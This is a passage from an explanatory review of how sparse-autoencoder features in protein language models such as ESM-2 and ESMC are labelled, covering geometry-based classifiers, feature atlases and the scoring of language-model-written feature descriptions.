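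The last row would describe a feature such as f/939, which fires on a single conserved residue of the Nudix box, a short motif in a family of enzymes. Such a feature has no active neighbours of either kind, so the test can't classify it, even though its label is very clear.

A 6 Å limit on the distance between backbones would miss some residues that work together, because two residues can touch through their side chains while their backbones are more than 8 Å apart.

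A feature can also pass the test without responding to any particular shape. Its active residues might cluster in a pocket in one protein and on a flat surface in another, and the averages would be the same. The test sorts features into types, but labelling them requires comparing the shapes themselves.

### Comparing the shape across proteins

Silberg and colleagues compare shapes by "feature-guided local structural alignment". The usual measure of similarity between two structures is the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD). A program pairs up the residues or atoms of the two structures, rotates and shifts one structure until it fits the other as closely as possible, and calculates

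$$\text{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert a_i - b_i\rVert^2}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the positions of the $i$-th pair and $N$ is the number of pairs. An RMSD of 0 Å means a perfect fit. Because the formula squares the distances, a few bad pairs can dominate it. If 99 pairs are 1 Å apart and one pair is 20 Å apart, the RMSD is 2.2 Å, although nearly everything fits to within 1 Å.

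RMSD is a poor way to compare whole proteins that are similar only in part. *Functional divergence of MdpS and MdpS2 reveals mucin-targeting strategies in Streptococcus oralis* compares two proteins from a mouth bacterium. Their predicted structures have a similar domain at the start of the chain, although only 25% of the residues there are identical. But aligning the full-length structures gives an RMSD of 22.8 Å, which on its own would suggest that the proteins have nothing in common.

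Silberg and colleagues avoid this problem by using the feature to choose what to align. According to Setlur and colleagues, the procedure takes the proteins where the feature fires most strongly and compares 100-residue neighbourhoods between them by RMSD. A feature is structurally consistent if these neighbourhoods fit closely across proteins. Silberg and colleagues found 615 of their 10,240 features (6%) to be consistent this way in unannotated proteins known only from environmental DNA.

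Smaller regions need a lower RMSD, because small pieces fit together more easily than large ones. Almost any two short helices, for example, fit each other well. For the few residues of an active site, *Generating functional and multistate proteins with a multimodal diffusion transformer* accepts a match only below 1.0 Å. *Structure-Based Strategy Reveals a Novel Ligand Binding Site in Staphylococcus aureus* warns that a low RMSD means little when the alignment covers only a few structural motifs, and it gives more weight to alignments that cover over 60%. A neighbourhood of 100 residues is large enough that a good fit is unlikely to be luck, but small enough to leave out unrelated domains.

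The method suits features such as f/8386, whose coil occurs in proteins with different functions. If those proteins have structures that match only around the coil, the coil is a plausible label. The method is less informative for a feature that fires on one protein family. The beta-lactamases that most strongly activate the feature found by Adams and colleagues share a fold, so their neighbourhoods would match closely even if the feature responded to the chemistry of the active site. Since a feature is active on only about 1% of a protein's residues, a match over 100 residues does not show what distinguishes the few that activate it.

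### Predicting activation from local geometry

Setlur and colleagues look at single residues instead. In proteins where a feature fires strongly, they test whether the shape of the chain around each residue predicts where the feature fires.

The method reduces each AlphaFold structure to one point per residue, at the central carbon atom (the alpha carbon), and joins the points into a line. It then takes a window of 21 residues around each residue, ten on either side, and describes it with 44 numbers. Some of these numbers also use half or twice as many residues on each side, or divide the window into thirds.

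| Measures | What they describe |
|---|---|
| Curvature | How sharply the line bends |
| Torsion | How the line twists, as an angle calculated from four consecutive points |
| Planarity | How nearly the points lie in one plane |
| End-to-end ratio and alignment | How straight the line is overall |
| Contacts | How many residues outside the window lie within 8 or 12 Å, and how distant they are in the sequence |
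| Composition | The shares of five groups of amino acids: glycine and proline, water-repelling, charged, polar and aromatic |

The end-to-end ratio is a simple example. It divides the straight-line distance between the ends of the window by the length of the path along the chain:

$$E = \frac{\lVert c_{i+10} - c_{i-10}\rVert}{\sum_{j=i-10}^{i+9}\lVert c_{j+1} - c_j\rVert}$$

where $c_i$ is the position of residue $i$. The path has 20 steps of about 3.8 Å, or 76 Å in total. A helix advances only about 1.5 Å per residue, so its ends are 30 Å apart and the ratio is about 0.4. A strand is nearly straight, and its ratio is close to 0.9.

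For each feature, Setlur and colleagues train a classifier on these numbers, using up to 500 of the proteins with the highest activations. They count the top fifth of the feature's non-zero activations in these proteins as active. The inactive examples include residues where the feature doesn't fire and residues where it fires weakly, with the weak ones being harder to tell from the active ones.

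The classifier is a gradient-boosted ensemble of 80 small decision trees. Each tree applies up to three yes-or-no tests in sequence, such as whether the end-to-end ratio is below 0.5 and then whether there are more than six contacts within 8 Å. Each new tree corrects some of the errors of the earlier ones, and together the trees give each residue a score.

Setlur and colleagues evaluate the scores by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. To draw the curve, they rank the residues by score and calculate precision and recall at each point down the list. The area is 1 if every active residue ranks above every inactive one. A random ranking gives about 0.01 here, roughly the share of residues that are active.

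Suppose 100 residues out of 10,000 are active and the classifier finds them at a steady precision of 0.3. Its PR-AUC is then 0.3, thirty times the chance level, but it flags 233 inactive residues in finding all 100 active ones. At a steady precision of 0.6, it would flag only 67 inactive residues.

### Most features are associated with geometry, but weakly

Setlur and colleagues call a feature "annotated" by geometry if its classifier scores significantly better than it does when they shuffle the active residues within each protein. They correct for the number of features tested to keep the expected share of false discoveries below 5%. They measure the annotated features' PR-AUC on 10,000 proteins outside the original sample.

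| | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features significantly associated with geometry | 84.4% | 92.8% | 94.5% |
| Of these, PR-AUC below 0.3 | 95.2% | 81.7% | 91.9% |
| Of these, PR-AUC from 0.3 to 0.6 | 3.3% | 12.2% | 6.5% |
| Of these, PR-AUC above 0.6 | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.6% |

In layer 4, about 9,500 of the 10,240 features are significantly associated with geometry, but geometry usually explains little about them. Only about 1,740 of these, or 17% of the whole dictionary, have a PR-AUC above 0.3, and about 575 exceed 0.6. Setlur and colleagues point out that significance measures only the departure from chance, and they concentrate on features above 0.3.

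Features also reach significance easily with the other methods. In layer 4, 79.2% of features are significantly associated with a position in the chain, such as the last ten residues or the middle third, but few people would accept "middle third" as the meaning of most of them. The figure is 77.6% for short sequence motifs and 61.5% for residue-level InterPro annotations. Together, the four residue-level methods and a protein-level comparison with InterPro cover 93.5% of features, only 0.7 percentage points more than geometry alone. Results for layer 6 of the larger ESM-2-35M were similar, with 92.9% of features associated with geometry.

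A feature with a low PR-AUC can still be related to structure, because the 44 numbers describe the path of the backbone but not the positions of side chains or of any bound metal or molecule. For instance, a feature that fires on cysteines that bind a zinc atom could depend entirely on the three-dimensional arrangement of their side chains, which the 44 numbers would capture only indirectly.

Conversely, a high PR-AUC could come partly from the composition measures, which are not geometric. A classifier for a glycine feature could do fairly well by detecting windows rich in glycine and proline. Setlur and colleagues checked this by counting the measures that contributed most to each classifier for the layer 4 features with a PR-AUC above 0.3. Nearly all described the backbone, so the better scores don't seem to depend much on composition.

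For some features, geometry is the only method that works well. Setlur and colleagues single out f/894, for which none of the databases, motifs or positions supplied an accurate annotation. (Their feature numbers refer to their own SAEs and don't correspond to Simon and Zou's.)

### Four features with the same database label

Geometry can also refine a label that a feature already has. In layer 4, Setlur and colleagues found four features whose best InterPro label was "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain". This is a domain that binds ATP, and it occurs in proteins as different as bacterial sensors and HSP90, which helps other proteins fold. They coloured the human protein Q15120, an enzyme that regulates how cells burn sugar, by each feature in turn:

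| Feature | Where it fires in the domain |
|---|---|
| f/6775 | The first and last thirds of a helix-rich region at one end |
| f/5508 | The middle third of that region |
| f/9608 | The stretches connecting it to a second helix-rich region |
| f/8254 | The second helix-rich region |

None of the features covers the whole domain. On proteins where more than one fired, their active residues did not overlap in 80.6% of comparisons. Each of the four classifiers had a PR-AUC above 0.65, so local geometry predicts these locations well.

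Setlur and colleagues find such cases automatically by comparing how much each classifier relies on each of the 44 measures. They treat these importances as a vector and calculate the cosine between the vectors of two features. The cosine is 1 if both classifiers rely on the same measures in the same proportions and 0 if they have no measures in common. They call the features geometrically distinguishable if the cosine is below 0.5. The median cosine for the four ATPase features was 0.25. Among the layer 4 features that shared one of 578 InterPro labels, 77.5% were distinguishable.

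This comparison can go wrong in both directions. An importance shows that a measure matters but not which values activate the feature, so if one feature fires where the chain is sharply curved and another where it is straight, both classifiers may rely on curvature, giving a cosine close to 1. Two classifiers for the same shape can also have a low cosine if one relies on curvature in the 21-residue window and the other on curvature in a narrower one. The 77.5% is therefore a rough estimate of how often features with the same label respond to different shapes. The ATPase example is more convincing because the coloured structures show the differences directly.

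### Could predicted structures mislead?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from structures predicted by AlphaFold, whose errors may not be independent of what ESM-2 has learned. Residues that touch tend to change together during evolution, because a change in one often has to be balanced by a change in the other. AlphaFold uses these patterns directly by comparing a protein's sequence with those of its relatives, and ESM-2 learns many of them in training.

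If such a pattern is misleading, AlphaFold may place two residues together that are apart in the real protein, and an ESM-2 feature may link the same two. The feature would then match the predicted structure because both are wrong in the same way. The problem would be more direct with structures from ESMFold, which takes ESM-2's own vectors as input.

Setlur and colleagues acknowledge this possible circularity. To check for it, they took seven proteins with experimentally determined structures and, for each protein, compared one feature's PR-AUC on the AlphaFold model and on the experimental structure.

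| Protein | RMSD between the two structures (Å) | Feature | Active residues | PR-AUC, AlphaFold | PR-AUC, experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P75804 | 0.13 | f/1498 | 182 | 0.974 | 0.965 |
| P0AC98 | 0.30 | f/7257 | 16 | 0.725 | 0.694 |
| Q46927 | 0.43 | f/6894 | 17 | 0.703 | 0.699 |
| Q47208 | 0.44 | f/2231 | 50 | 0.492 | 0.500 |
| P0ABE5 | 0.44 | f/6603 | 39 | 0.987 | 0.960 |
| P0ADR8 | 1.51 | f/2231 | 28 | 0.488 | 0.516 |
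| Q46901 | 4.96 | f/4441 | 12 | 0.302 | 0.283 |

The scores differ by at most 0.031, and Setlur and colleagues conclude that AlphaFold's models are probably not driving their results. This is reassuring, but the check is weak because the predicted and experimental structures are less than 0.5 Å apart in five of the seven proteins, so the scores could hardly have differed. Shared errors would show up where AlphaFold is wrong, and only Q46901 has a large discrepancy. That discrepancy may not be an error, since proteins can change shape when they bind something. The score for Q46901 also barely changed, but it was already low and is based on 12 active residues.

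For well-studied proteins, AlphaFold's predicted structures are usually accurate enough to support a label such as "fires on this helix". Such a label is less certain for proteins from environmental DNA, whose predicted structures have lower confidence.

Even with accurate structures, a feature that follows a group of coevolving residues will look structural whether or not ESM-2 represents shape, because residues that touch coevolve. Setlur and colleagues also suppressed some features and measured the effect on ESM-2's predicted contacts, which tests more directly what the features do.

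Some evidence suggests that a model learns different features when its training includes structure. *RumiFold* compares SAEs trained on the internal memory of a folding model with SAEs trained on the language-model vectors it receives as input. The input had more labelled features, most of which detect protein families, but learning to fold added features for specific sites.

### From a prediction to a readable label

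A classifier with a PR-AUC of 0.9 predicts very well where a feature fires, but a biologist still can't read it as a label. Its 80 trees can each contain up to seven tests, for a total of up to 560 tests on 44 numbers. The importances of those numbers are a simpler summary, but they are often hard to put into words. For f/373, the most important number is the average distance along the sequence between a residue and the residues within 12 Å of it. The feature may have something to do with contacts between distant parts of the chain, but the importance doesn't show whether the feature fires where that distance is large or small.

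The study's readable descriptions came from people looking at coloured structures. For example, they described f/8518 as firing on strand-rich regions with a strong twist. They also found where the four ATPase features fire by visual inspection, and readers can inspect other features the same way in the online viewer, Geopedia. So the classifier is most useful for finding, among thousands of features, the few hundred whose structures are worth looking at.

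Silberg and colleagues used a language model to search the literature for more specific names and, according to Setlur and colleagues, found them for six of eight features. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* reports that GPT-5 described all 16,384 features in an ESMC dictionary and classified 3,096 of them, or 19%, as structural motifs, more than in any other category the paper lists. This share is much closer to the 17% of Setlur and colleagues' features with a PR-AUC above 0.3 than to the 93% with a significant association, although the models and criteria differ too much for a direct comparison.

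A label can describe the shape accurately and still be wrong about what activates the feature. The classifier learns from proteins that strongly activate the feature, and these may all belong to one family. Within a single fold, the 44 numbers can be enough to identify a location. In Adams and colleagues' example, the central helix of the beta-lactamases has its own combination of length, bends and contacts, which a classifier can use to find it. A high PR-AUC would then show that the feature always fires at the same place in the fold, but not that it responds to the shape there.

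One could separate the two by looking for the same local shape in unrelated proteins and checking whether the feature fires there, much as Adams and colleagues did for their beta-lactamase feature. Setlur and colleagues' test on proteins from environmental DNA doesn't separate them, because it includes only proteins on which the feature already fires.

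## What do the interactive feature atlases show?

A feature atlas is a website where a reader can look up a feature and see which proteins activate it, and where in each protein. Its makers have already run the language model and the SAE on many thousands of proteins, so the reader doesn't need a powerful computer or any code. Simon and Zou made InterPLM.ai, Adams and colleagues made InterProt (easily confused with the InterPro database), and Setlur and colleagues made Geopedia. Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, made the much larger *ESM Atlas*, which covers the newer model ESMC.

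| Atlas | Model | Layers | Features per layer | Main display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterPLM.ai | ESM-2-8M | All six | 10,240 | Plots of all features, coloured proteins, Swiss-Prot matches |
| InterProt | ESM-2-650M | Several | 4,096 in the comparison of layers | Aligned sequences and coloured structures |
| Geopedia | ESM-2-8M | All six | 10,240 | Several kinds of annotation for each feature |
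| ESM Atlas | ESMC-6B | Layer 60 | 16,384 | Proteins grouped by their features, with written descriptions |

Feature numbers are specific to each layer, even within one atlas. For example, f/3147 in layer 4 of InterPLM.ai is unrelated to f/3147 in layer 5.

### Three atlases of ESM-2

InterPLM.ai has four views of each layer. The first plots how common each feature is across proteins against how strongly it activates within a protein. Features range from those that fire on single residues in many proteins to those that fire along the complete sequences of one family. The second view shows whether a feature's active residues cluster along the chain or in the folded protein. The third maps similar features near one another, and the fourth lists Swiss-Prot matches.

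For each feature, InterProt aligns the sequences that activate it most strongly, so that corresponding residues are in the same column, and colours their structures by activation. Users can also enter their own sequences.

Geopedia shows side by side the best result from each of several labelling methods, which use InterPro annotations, short sequence motifs, position in the chain and local geometry. Setlur and colleagues call a method "primary" for a feature if it is the only one with a significant result. The share of features significantly associated with InterPro annotations of particular residues rises from 42.0% in layer 2 to 61.5% in layer 4 and 67.7% in layer 6, while the share for InterPro annotations of whole proteins stays between 56% and 57%.

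The scores in such a comparison are on different scales. A random classifier has a PR-AUC of about 0.01 for geometry, but chance gives a median F1 of about 0.5 for whole-protein InterPro labels. An F1 of 0.55 for a protein family may therefore be weaker evidence than a PR-AUC of 0.3 for geometry. Geopedia also converts continuous scores into yes-or-no predictions, which are easier to compare with annotations but don't show how close a residue's score was to the cut-off.

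### The ESMC features and their atlas

*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* credits the dictionary of 16,384 features to Candido and colleagues (*Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, 2026 preprint). Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview*, the first-hand description of the released SAE, confirms the dictionary's size and the limit of 64 active features per residue. Biohub trained SAEs on every layer of three ESMC models but concentrated on layers about three quarters of the way through, because representations there often worked best across different prediction tasks. Only the features of the SAE behind the ESM Atlas have written descriptions.

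A "multi-agent system" wrote these descriptions from each feature's activations on Swiss-Prot proteins. Biohub's documentation of the features doesn't name the language model the system used, but *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* identifies it as GPT-5. The complete table, *ESMC SAE Features*, lists each feature's summary, activation pattern, category, example protein families, most strongly activating proteins and the ten features with the most similar decoder vectors. It also gives an activation threshold above which the description should be reliable.

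Simon and Zou's three collagen features in InterPLM fire on the glycine at every third position. The atlas entry f/9, according to its description, fires on the two positions between the glycines and hardly at all on the glycines themselves. The description also mentions helices that cross membranes and other stretches rich in proline and glycine, but the table lists the feature only under "Repeat" because each feature has just one category.

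Unlike the other atlases, which start from a feature, the ESM Atlas starts from proteins. It covers 6.8 billion sequences, with predicted structures for about 1.1 billion, and sorts the proteins into 7.7 million clusters by the features they activate. Biohub's *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas* describes how a researcher would use it to find the features behind a protein's function and then search for other proteins with the same features, including proteins without database annotations.

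Biohub offers a way to make features comparable within a protein by rescaling their activations:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{activation}}{\text{maximum activation}} \times \log\frac{N}{n}$$

Here $N$ is the number of proteins in UniRef90, a database of about 208 million sequences, and $n$ is the number that activate the feature. About 4.6 million activate f/0, which marks the Nudix box, and about 50.7 million activate f/9, so their scores at full strength are 3.8 and 1.4. This scoring brings distinctive features to the top of a protein's list, but it also favours features for particular families over general ones, such as a feature for any helix, even if the general ones matter as much to the model.

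Other viewers include EvolutionaryScale's *SAE Feature Viewer*, which colours protein structures by feature activation, and one for the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, announced in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The makers of InterPLM.ai, InterProt and Geopedia have published their code, and anyone can download the ESMC feature table, so these resources may remain available if the websites go offline.

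### Labelling one feature in InterProt

The beta-lactamase feature that Adams and colleagues describe is a good one for practising labelling. A user would start with the aligned sequences at the top of the feature's list. These are beta-lactamases, and the highlighted residues line up because the feature activates on the same part of each. At this stage, the user can only give the feature a label such as "a conserved stretch of beta-lactamases".

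The coloured structures improve the label to "central helix of beta-lactamases", but "helix of this shape" would fit the same pictures.

To choose between the two labels, the user has to look at the weaker activations. Adams and colleagues plot a histogram of the highest activation in every sequence that activates the feature at all. The activations on similar helices in other families are marginal, which supports the narrower label. They aren't zero, though, so a careful user would record that the feature activates strongly on the central helix of beta-lactamases and weakly on similar helices elsewhere.

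Adams and colleagues contrast this with a feature for disordered regions, which fires in proteins from many families. Its examples share little except disorder, so the label is much easier to defend.

Users can enter custom sequences to test separately properties that always occur together in natural proteins. For example, a user can change a few residues of the helix, leave the rest alone and see whether the feature still fires. If the feature stops firing after changes near the active site but not after changes in the helix, the label "central helix" describes where the feature fires but not what it depends on. Such results are tentative because an altered sequence may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

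### Patterns of activation and protein families

Adams and colleagues also use rules to sort features by their activation patterns on their top sequences. The examples below are features described earlier, including some from other SAEs.

| Pattern | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Point | Fires on single residues at a time | One conserved residue of the Nudix box |
| Periodic | Fires at a regular interval, every *n* residues | The glycines of collagen, where *n* is 3 |
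| Motif | Fires on a short, medium or long unbroken stretch | A signal peptide |
| Domain | Fires over nearly the entire sequence | A feature covering the whole of a small enzyme |

"Domain" has an unusual meaning here. A feature that activates across one complete domain of a three-domain protein would count as a motif, because it is inactive on most of the sequence.

These classes narrow down a feature's possible labels, although they don't describe its biological meaning. A point feature might mark a catalytic residue but is very unlikely to mark a whole domain. Features with long unbroken activations are more common in the earlier layers of ESM-2-650M, and those with shorter activations are more common in the later layers. Adams and colleagues suggest that short, specific activations may be more useful near the output, where the model predicts an amino acid for each position.

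Their second classification is based on whether a feature is specific to one protein family. They predict that a protein belongs to the family if the feature's activation on it exceeds a threshold. They compare these predictions with InterPro's families, using Swiss-Prot proteins clustered at 30% sequence identity, and call the feature family-specific if its F1 exceeds 0.7 at a suitable threshold.

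For a family with 50 members in the data, a feature could pass by exceeding the threshold on all 50 members and as many as 42 other proteins, or on only 27 members and no other proteins. "Family-specific" features can therefore be fairly broad or respond to only part of a family. The test also ignores where in the protein the feature activates, so it is most useful alongside the activation pattern.

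The number of family-specific features is highest in the early to middle layers. It also rises when Adams and colleagues allow fewer features to be active at once or make the dictionary larger. The share of family features in an atlas therefore depends partly on how its makers trained the SAE.

A search for a general active-site feature may often turn up family features instead. In *RumiFold*, an SAE trained on ESMC vectors had a dedicated feature for only 7 of 69 active-site concepts. An SAE trained on the folding model's internal memory had dedicated features for 13, which rose to 19 after the folding model had also learned to predict Gene Ontology terms.

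### What a feature's neighbours add

The map in InterPLM.ai positions features by their decoder vectors, the directions they add to the reconstructed vector when they fire. UMAP arranges these 320-number vectors on a flat surface, keeping similar ones close together as far as possible. Simon and Zou coloured the features that match the 20 most common Swiss-Prot labels and looked for groups.

One group contains the kinase features that share a binding-site label. To compare three of them, Simon and Zou took the protein that activated each one most strongly and measured the other two features on it. Every feature stayed above 80% of its own maximum. A user who saw only the top proteins would call all three "kinase" and might take them for duplicates. The user would have to plot them on the same protein to see that they activate at different positions in the binding site.

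The comparison adds a location to each label. Simon and Zou also infer that the three features identify similar subtypes of kinase. This is plausible, but it rests on only three proteins, each an extreme example for one of the features. The features in the beta-barrel group differ instead in breadth, since only f/1503 is limited to TonB-dependent receptors.

Neighbouring features don't always share a label. In the ESMC table, f/7 marks one position in every seven along coiled coils, which are long helices wound around each other. This feature and the collagen feature f/9 are each among the other's ten nearest neighbours, and four other features are on both lists. Collagen and coiled coils have different sequences and kinds of helix, but both are long, repetitive and rod-like. Their similarity is informative, but a user who copied the label of one feature to the other would be wrong.

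A pattern may also have no feature of its own. The LessWrong post *Weird Features in Protein LLMs* directly examines ESMC's vectors for a protein from InterProt made mostly of long helices. Residues seven positions apart have similar vectors, and the post argues that this repeating pattern, rather than any single direction, represents the helix. An SAE would have to divide such a pattern among several features, so an atlas that displays features one at a time would show only parts of it.

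### Why the top examples look so convincing

Every atlas begins with the strongest examples, which are usually the tidiest. The ESMC table lists the top 100 UniRef90 proteins for f/9, or about one in 500,000 of the 50.7 million that activate it. Many of the other activations are probably weak and unimportant, since a TopK SAE can keep up to 64 features active even at a residue with few distinctive properties. But a user can't tell from the top 100 where the important activations end.

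The choice of database also affects how common strong activation appears. The five strongest UniRef90 proteins for f/12 have nearly equal activations, between 23.9 and 24.2, so the feature seems to have plenty of equally good examples. This may be because UniRef90 merges only sequences that are at least 90% identical, which lets close relatives fill the top places. The table also lists the strongest proteins in a part of Swiss-Prot from which Biohub removed close relatives. There, the activation falls from 20.7 for the first protein to 14.8 for the third and 8.5 for the fourth, which suggests that strong activation is rare among the well-studied proteins on which the description is based.

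Even the residues that strongly activate a feature can be of several kinds. Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, plotted the residues that strongly activate each of 24 features from a dictionary fitted to layer 60 of a protein model. Most of the plots have a dense centre with a few arms, and the arms have different annotations. For feature 8177, 30.1% of the annotated residues in one arm are labelled DUF1214, a domain of unknown function, compared with 0.7% in the other arms. A large arm could crowd the others out of an ordinary list of top proteins, and the user would then name the feature after that arm alone.

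A list of activating proteins also leaves out family members that don't activate the feature, such as the beta-lactamases that the central-helix feature misses. Without them, a user can't tell whether the label should be "beta-lactamases" or "some beta-lactamases". The family-specificity score does account for these misses.

The features shown in papers are a further selection. Simon and Zou identified the groups on their map by hand, and Adams and colleagues chose clear examples for their figures. These examples show that interpretable features exist, but we can't tell from them how many of the thousands of other features are equally clear.

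### Would another reader choose the same label?

Simon and Zou acknowledge that judging whether a feature is interpretable "remains subjective" and is harder for proteins than for text or images because it requires specialist knowledge. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* recommends viewers like InterPLM to speed up experts' work, but seeing the same pictures sooner doesn't ensure that two experts will interpret them the same way.

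To test whether SAE features are easier to interpret than ordinary neurons, biologists could independently rate a mix of neurons and randomly chosen features without knowing which was which. The feature analysis in Adams and colleagues' February 2025 preprint includes no such rating. It reports that many features correspond to recognizable biological concepts, but not how many a reader could name.

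Users can roughly estimate the share of features that can be named by picking feature numbers at random and trying to name each one, but a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. Naming 12 out of 20 features gives an estimate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. With 60 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 50% to 70%. The figure measures how often a person can think of a name, and a name that fits the top examples may not fit other proteins.

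## How do language models describe features, and how accurate are the descriptions?

Interpreting all 10,240 features of a layer by looking at coloured structures would take too long, but a language model can describe every one, including those that match no database entry. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic, describe 1,200 randomly chosen InterPLM features. To test each description, they had Claude use it to predict how strongly the feature would fire on a second set of proteins.

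### From a table of proteins to a sentence

In the usual method for text, the language model is given only the passages where a feature fires most strongly. Simon and Zou instead gave Claude proteins from the whole range of activation. For each feature, they found the highest activation in each of 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins and divided the scale from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins. They took ten proteins from the top bin, two from each of the other nine, and ten random proteins in which the feature didn't fire. This adds up to 38, although the main text of the preprint gives the total as 40.

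Weaker examples can prevent some of the mistakes that come from looking only at the strongest ones. If a feature's activation reaches 0.95 on beta-lactamases and 0.3 on other enzymes with a similar helix, Claude can mention both in the description. But each bin has only two proteins, and the ten inactive ones help little because a random Swiss-Prot protein usually has nothing in common with the family that activates the feature most. The most informative inactive protein would be a beta-lactamase, which random sampling will hardly ever pick.

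The test requires a second set of proteins with the same spread of activations, so each feature needs many proteins that activate it strongly. Where fewer than 20 proteins reached the top bin, Simon and Zou added proteins from the bin below to reach 20. They excluded a feature if fewer than 20 proteins had a peak activation above 0.7, so the test results don't apply to those features. This probably removed many features for small families, as well as features where one protein's exceptionally high activation sets the top of the scale.

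Claude received the proteins as a table. Each row contained a protein's Swiss-Prot record, its highest activation to the nearest bin, the positions of the activated residues and the amino acids at those positions. The record holds much more than the annotations that Simon and Zou matched to features by F1:

| Information in the Swiss-Prot record | In the F1 matching | In Claude's table |
|---|---|---|
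| Active sites, binding sites, helices, strands, domains, motifs | Yes | Yes |
| Membrane-spanning regions, DNA-binding regions, repeats | No | Yes |
| Protein name, gene names, organism, full sequence | No | Yes |
| Protein family, enzyme number, Gene Ontology function terms | No | Yes |
| Free text on function, reaction and cofactors | No | Yes |

In the prompt, Simon and Zou asked Claude to work out what predicts two columns of the table: the feature's highest activation in each protein and the amino acids at the most activated positions. They suggested the pattern might be a protein family, a structural motif, a sequence motif or a functional role. They also asked where in the sequence the feature activates and which annotations lie nearby.

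Claude then wrote a detailed description and a one-sentence summary. The detailed description of f/9047, a glycosyltransferase feature with no Swiss-Prot match, gives a range of activation for each group of proteins:

- 0.9 to 1.0 for glycosyltransferases, particularly glycogen synthases
- 0.3 to 0.8 for other transferases and synthetases that bind similar molecules
- 0 for proteins that don't bind sugars or nucleotides

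It also places the activated residues at around positions 280 to 450 and lists them as glycine, alanine or proline. The summary keeps the amino acids and the sugar-binding location but leaves out the ranges and the position numbers.

For the test, Claude received the detailed description, the Swiss-Prot records of the second set of proteins, and an empty table. It had to fill in the highest activation it expected anywhere in each protein's sequence.

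### A median correlation of 0.72

Simon and Zou compared the predictions with the measured activations by Pearson's correlation coefficient:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(p_i - \bar{p})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the highest activation measured in protein $i$, $p_i$ is Claude's prediction, and $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{p}$ are the averages. A value of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship. The median over the 1,200 features was 0.72.

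Simon and Zou list nine features with their summaries and scores. Six of them show the range:

| Feature | Claude's summary, shortened | r |
|---|---|---|
| f/9390 | Nudix box, particularly the residues that bind metal ions | 0.98 |
| f/2469 | Outer-membrane beta barrels, particularly near binding sites | 0.85 |
| f/10091 | Water-repelling residues in the catalytic regions of N-acetyltransferases | 0.83 |
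| f/4616 | Glycines in collagen repeats and in motifs that bind GTP | 0.76 |
| f/1503 | Binding loops of TonB-dependent transporters | 0.73 |
| f/3147 | Leucines and cysteines in leucine-rich repeats and metal-binding motifs | 0.70 |

Eight of the nine listed features score above the median, so the list is somewhat better than a random selection would be. The scores also measure the detailed descriptions, not the summaries that a reader would use as labels. Claude scored 0.80 on f/9047 with three ranges of activation to work from, and it would probably have scored lower with the summary alone.

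The correlation between a feature's description score and its Swiss-Prot F1 was 0.11, so one accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other. Simon and Zou conclude that descriptions can characterize many features whether or not the database has a category for them. If so, this is an advantage over database matching. But F1 depends on which residues a feature fires on, while the description score depends on which proteins contain a strongly firing residue, so a weak correlation is unsurprising even for features with good labels of both kinds.

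A good description can also get a low score. Claude predicted the activations of f/8386, the coil feature, less well than those of the other two features that Simon and Zou show alongside it. They suggest that this is because Swiss-Prot has no annotation for the coil and the proteins that have it vary in function. Even the correct label, "hexapeptide beta helix", would be hard to apply to a protein whose record doesn't mention one, so the test favours features whose meaning is easy to look up in the records.

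### Which proteins fire, but not which residues

The highest activation in a protein is a single number, so the test can't show whether Claude knows where in the protein the feature fires. An idealised version of the 38 proteins shows how high the correlation can go without any such knowledge. Suppose that ten proteins have an activation of 0, two each have 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.85, and ten have 0.95. A predictor gives 1 to the 18 proteins above 0.5 and 0 to the other 20. The average activation is 0.463 and the average prediction is 0.474, which gives

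$$r = \frac{6.76}{\sqrt{5.72 \times 9.47}} \approx 0.92$$

This predictor knows nothing about positions and uses only two values, yet it would beat most of Claude's descriptions. Cruder predictors also do well:

| Proteins that get a prediction of 1 (the rest get 0) | r |
|---|---|
| The 18 with an activation above 0.5 | 0.92 |
| The ten with an activation of 0.95 | 0.75 |
| All 28 in which the feature fires at all | 0.71 |

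A predictor that recognised only the ten strongest proteins, or only the ten inactive ones, would therefore get a correlation of about 0.72. For a feature that responds to a single protein family, the family's name might be enough to do either. Claude's median of 0.72 is thus compatible with descriptions that contain little more than a family name. It doesn't show that Claude used either shortcut, because its predictions are graded and contain several kinds of error.

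Real samples also contain far more inactive proteins than the test does. Suppose a feature fires at 0.95 in 100 out of 10,000 proteins and not at all in the others. Using the feature's description, Claude predicts 1 for all 100 active proteins, but also for 2% of the 9,900 inactive ones. In a test with ten inactive proteins, Claude would usually make no mistakes. Over all 10,000 proteins, the correlation between predicted and actual activations would fall to 0.57, and two thirds of the proteins Claude predicts to be active would be inactive.

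OpenAI's test for text was stricter about location, because the language model had to predict an activation for every word. The equivalent for proteins would be a prediction for every residue, or about 11,400 numbers for 38 proteins of 300 residues. A test needing fewer predictions could cover only the amino acid and approximate position of the peak. In their first prompt, Simon and Zou asked Claude for a description that predicts the amino acids at the peak, but in their second they asked it to predict only the activation. They therefore did not test the descriptions' statements about amino acids, binding sites and positions.

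### The two labels of f/1503

Feature f/1503 has two labels that seem to disagree. Database matching gives "TonB-dependent receptor beta barrel", with an F1 of 0.998, but Claude's summary places the feature on the "extracellular substrate binding loops" of these transporters. The barrel's strands form a wall inside the membrane, while the loops join the strands outside the cell, where the nutrient arrives.

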